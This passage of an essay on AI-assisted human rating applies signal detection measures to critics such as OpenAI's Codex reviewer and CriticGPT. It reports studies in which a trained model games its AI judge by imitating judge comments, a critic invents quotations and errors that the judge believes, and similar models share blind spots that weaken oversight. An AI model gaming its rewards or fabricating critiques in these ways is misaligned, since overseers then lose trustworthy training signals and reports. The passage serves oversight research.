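| Rater alone | 30 | 95 | 395 |
| Looser criterion, same sensitivity | 20 | 209 | 409 |
| Higher sensitivity, no extra false alarms | 20 | 95 | 295 |

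The change in criterion that strengthened the training signal makes this rater a slightly worse monitor. If missed flaws and false alarms are equally bad, the optimal β rises to 19, and a rater with a d' of 1.03 should flag almost nothing.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI made this kind of choice for the code reviewer it built into Codex, its coding assistant. In a post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They judge a possible comment by its expected value:

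P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth making if it has at least a 27% chance of being correct, but one about a bug that would take only ten minutes needs at least an 80% chance. A single confidence threshold for all comments would therefore let through too many minor complaints or hold back too many serious ones.

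Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical problems or as many as possible, but this involves a trade-off, like CriticGPT's, between catching more problems and raising fewer false alarms. By contrast, when an earlier GPT-5 reviewer was allowed to read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and also raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling flawed code from sound code.

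Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for checks used in training, which should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. The H − F argument supports this, but only up to the point where extra false alarms outweigh extra hits. The researchers also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checks may become overly cautious or write in a stylized way that frustrates users. That danger depends on which sound answers the checks flag, as well as how many.

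### Random and consistent false complaints

If raters wrongly flag 20% of sound answers at random, a sound answer's score falls on average by a fifth of the penalty for a flag. The model cannot avoid this loss by changing how it writes sound answers, so the false complaints mostly add noise. They also narrow the gap between H and F.

Now suppose that a fifth of sound programs use recursion, in which a function calls itself, and that raters object to all of these and to no other sound programs. F is still 0.20, but the model can now avoid the penalty by not using recursion, even where recursion is the best solution. If raters flag only 60% of flawed programs without recursion, the model is penalized less often for submitting one of those than for submitting a sound recursive program.

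A critic can turn random false complaints into consistent ones without changing F. Ten raters working alone will make somewhat different mistakes. If the same critic assists all ten, it may suggest the same mistaken objection whenever an answer has a certain feature. Even if raters accept that objection only a third of the time, it will appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn from it. A developer needs to know which false complaints raters accept, because the average over-acceptance rate would not show this pattern.

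Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, they argue, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is a fair description of random rejections, but consistently rejecting one kind of sound work teaches the model to avoid it.

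### Comparing two answers

Developers often train reward models on raters' choices between two answers. Raters must pick one, so a shift in their criterion largely cancels out. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques side by side because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks.

When raters compare pieces of work with each other, being readier to complain does much less harm, but also much less good. In training based on such comparisons, a critic therefore has to help raters tell flawed work from sound work to be useful.

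If critiques make raters readier to complain, the effect cancels out when comparing two answers only if it lowers both scores equally. A longer answer gives raters more chances to make false complaints. Suppose each paragraph of a sound answer draws 0.1 false complaints on average, and the rater deducts one point for each complaint. A ten-paragraph answer then loses 1 point and a two-paragraph answer loses 0.2. If critiques double the rate of false complaints, the gap grows from 0.8 to 1.6 points. A model trained on these scores would learn to leave things out, even if no complaint was about length.

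### Why it matters whose sensitivity rose

Early in training, a developer may not care whether better ratings come from a more discerning rater or a good critic, because the rewards are the same. The difference appears once the model has learned to avoid the flaws the critic can find.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of flaw equally often. An AI critic names 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it names 45% overall. Training penalizes the first kind heavily and may eliminate it. If it does, the critic will name only 10% of the remaining flaws, although the critic has not changed. A test of critique assistance before training would then greatly overstate how well it works afterwards.

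The critic is most likely to miss a flaw that the trained model also fails to recognize. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

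Using a critic from another company may not solve the problem of shared blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate how often critics would share a blind spot, because even independent forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

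OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model. To check for shared weaknesses, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often programmers changed their code after the reviewer commented on it. Changes followed 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But if the model misses a flaw both when writing and when reviewing, there is no comment to count, so neither figure includes that flaw. In a separate test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found more of them in human-written code.

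A critic can also mislead raters, either because it is mistaken or because its training rewarded persuasive criticism. The rater's ability to reject false complaints is then the last protection, and a rater who accepts every complaint passes the critic's errors into the reward. Raters also have to keep looking for flaws on their own, because rejecting false complaints doesn't reveal flaws the critic left out.

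Some work may be too difficult for raters to judge, even with an AI critique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that people may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and suggests having another AI critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) hypothesizes that people can still judge these higher-level critiques when they can no longer judge the work itself. A second critic could expose false complaints, but if it has the same blind spot as the first, it won't catch the flaws the first one missed.

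Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on scalable oversight measures only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A judge who is right for the wrong reason may fail on harder problems, where a false complaint no longer happens to lead to the correct verdict. Their datasets therefore record what experts judged to be wrong with each flawed answer.

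### The case that a good critic is enough

A developer can reasonably reply that training needs good labels, whether or not raters become more discerning. If a critic working alone flags 80% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones, its H − F is 0.75. A rater who copied its verdicts would provide a much stronger training signal than any version of the rater in the running example.

Experiments by Elasky and colleagues support this argument, although their judges were language models instead of people. The experiments paired stronger models, which proposed and criticized answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with weaker models that judged whether the answers were right. In three of five pairings, judges who saw a critic's arguments accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than judges who saw only the proposer's defense, and rejected right answers about as often.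 H rose while F stayed about level, so the judge and critic together became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Nearly all the improvement came from the critic. The judges ended up about as good as the critic at classifying answers, and a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. The other two pairings did not improve. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Before relying on a critic and a judge, a developer can test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge keeps checking answers when it has a critic.

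There is also evidence that people improve AI judgments by filtering them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models selected the preference data used to train it, and by 2.3 points when people did. People may not need to check everything. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers combined AI labels with human labels for 6–7% of the data, choosing the examples where human feedback would be most useful. Models trained on this mix did better than models trained on human labels alone or on a mix with randomly chosen human-labeled examples.

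These results make a good case for using a precise critic and directing raters' attention carefully. Blind spots remain a problem, because the critic's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) were measured on answers from a model that had not yet learned to adapt to it. That case depends on whether H − F stays high during training.

### Have assisted labels trained better models?

No published experiment appears to have compared models trained on human ratings made with and without critiques. The closest test used an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right, and its votes provided the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

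In one version, the judge received only the solution, and in another it also received a critique of up to about 150 words. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques, and a critique's reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution. A third version used no judge and rewarded correct answers, to show how much the model could improve.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
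|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but it made a larger difference later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated comments from the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

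Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which reflects both kinds of error and is zero when H equals F. The correlation stayed fairly steady with a critic and declined without one. However, a change of criterion can also affect it. If half the answers are flawed, loosening the criterion alone raises the correlation for the rater in the running example from 0.35 to 0.39, while higher sensitivity raises it to 0.52. A steady correlation therefore means that the verdicts remained informative, but it does not fully separate sensitivity from criterion.

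Training with a critic was also slower, because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The slower training could explain some of the delay before the judge's performance declined, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic was not reliably honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it won on almost all problems by writing at great length. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

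In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone, perhaps because the solver learned to produce flaws they missed. CriticGPT was also fixed during the experiments with contractors, so its success there may not last if a developer trains a model against it. In another preliminary experiment, the judge saw two solutions at once without a critic, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster, so a judge comparing answers can still prefer one for the wrong reasons.

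The closest evidence on human raters is a smaller test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The same people labeled preference data under three conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. All three models started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0.

| What raters could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
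| The same, with search engines and AI assistants as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain from the notes is uncertain, because the three sets of examples had already produced differences of up to 0.6 points before the test. The gain from the full set of tools is much clearer and shows that assistance can make human labels more useful for training. But those tools included web searches and running code, so the gain cannot be attributed to critiques. The test also does not separate hits from false alarms.

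Researchers have also trained models on the critiques themselves. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model's critiques to improve a stronger one. Before any training, they tested whether critiques helped the stronger model revise its answers to difficult science questions. Given 16 attempts at each question, the model found the right answer to 84% of the questions on its own and 90% with critiques. When the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 83%. They therefore filtered the critiques before training, but one of their two tests was whether the revised answer was correct, and a developer who needs critique assistance usually has no answer key to check that.

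Training a critic to be helpful does not necessarily make it a better judge of correctness either. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes critics that became better at helping a model improve its answers but made little progress at telling right answers from wrong ones. To address this, the researchers rewarded the critic first for judging correctness, and only then for giving useful feedback.

Critiques may also carry more information than the verdicts that accompany them. In *EnGRICH* (2026), researchers kept the same 60,000 preference labels and added human-written critiques to between 3,000 and 12,000 of them. The reward model improved as they added more critiques. If developers trained a reward model this way on complaints from assisted raters, accepting a false complaint would matter even when the rater's verdict was right, because the model would learn the false reason along with the correct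 label.
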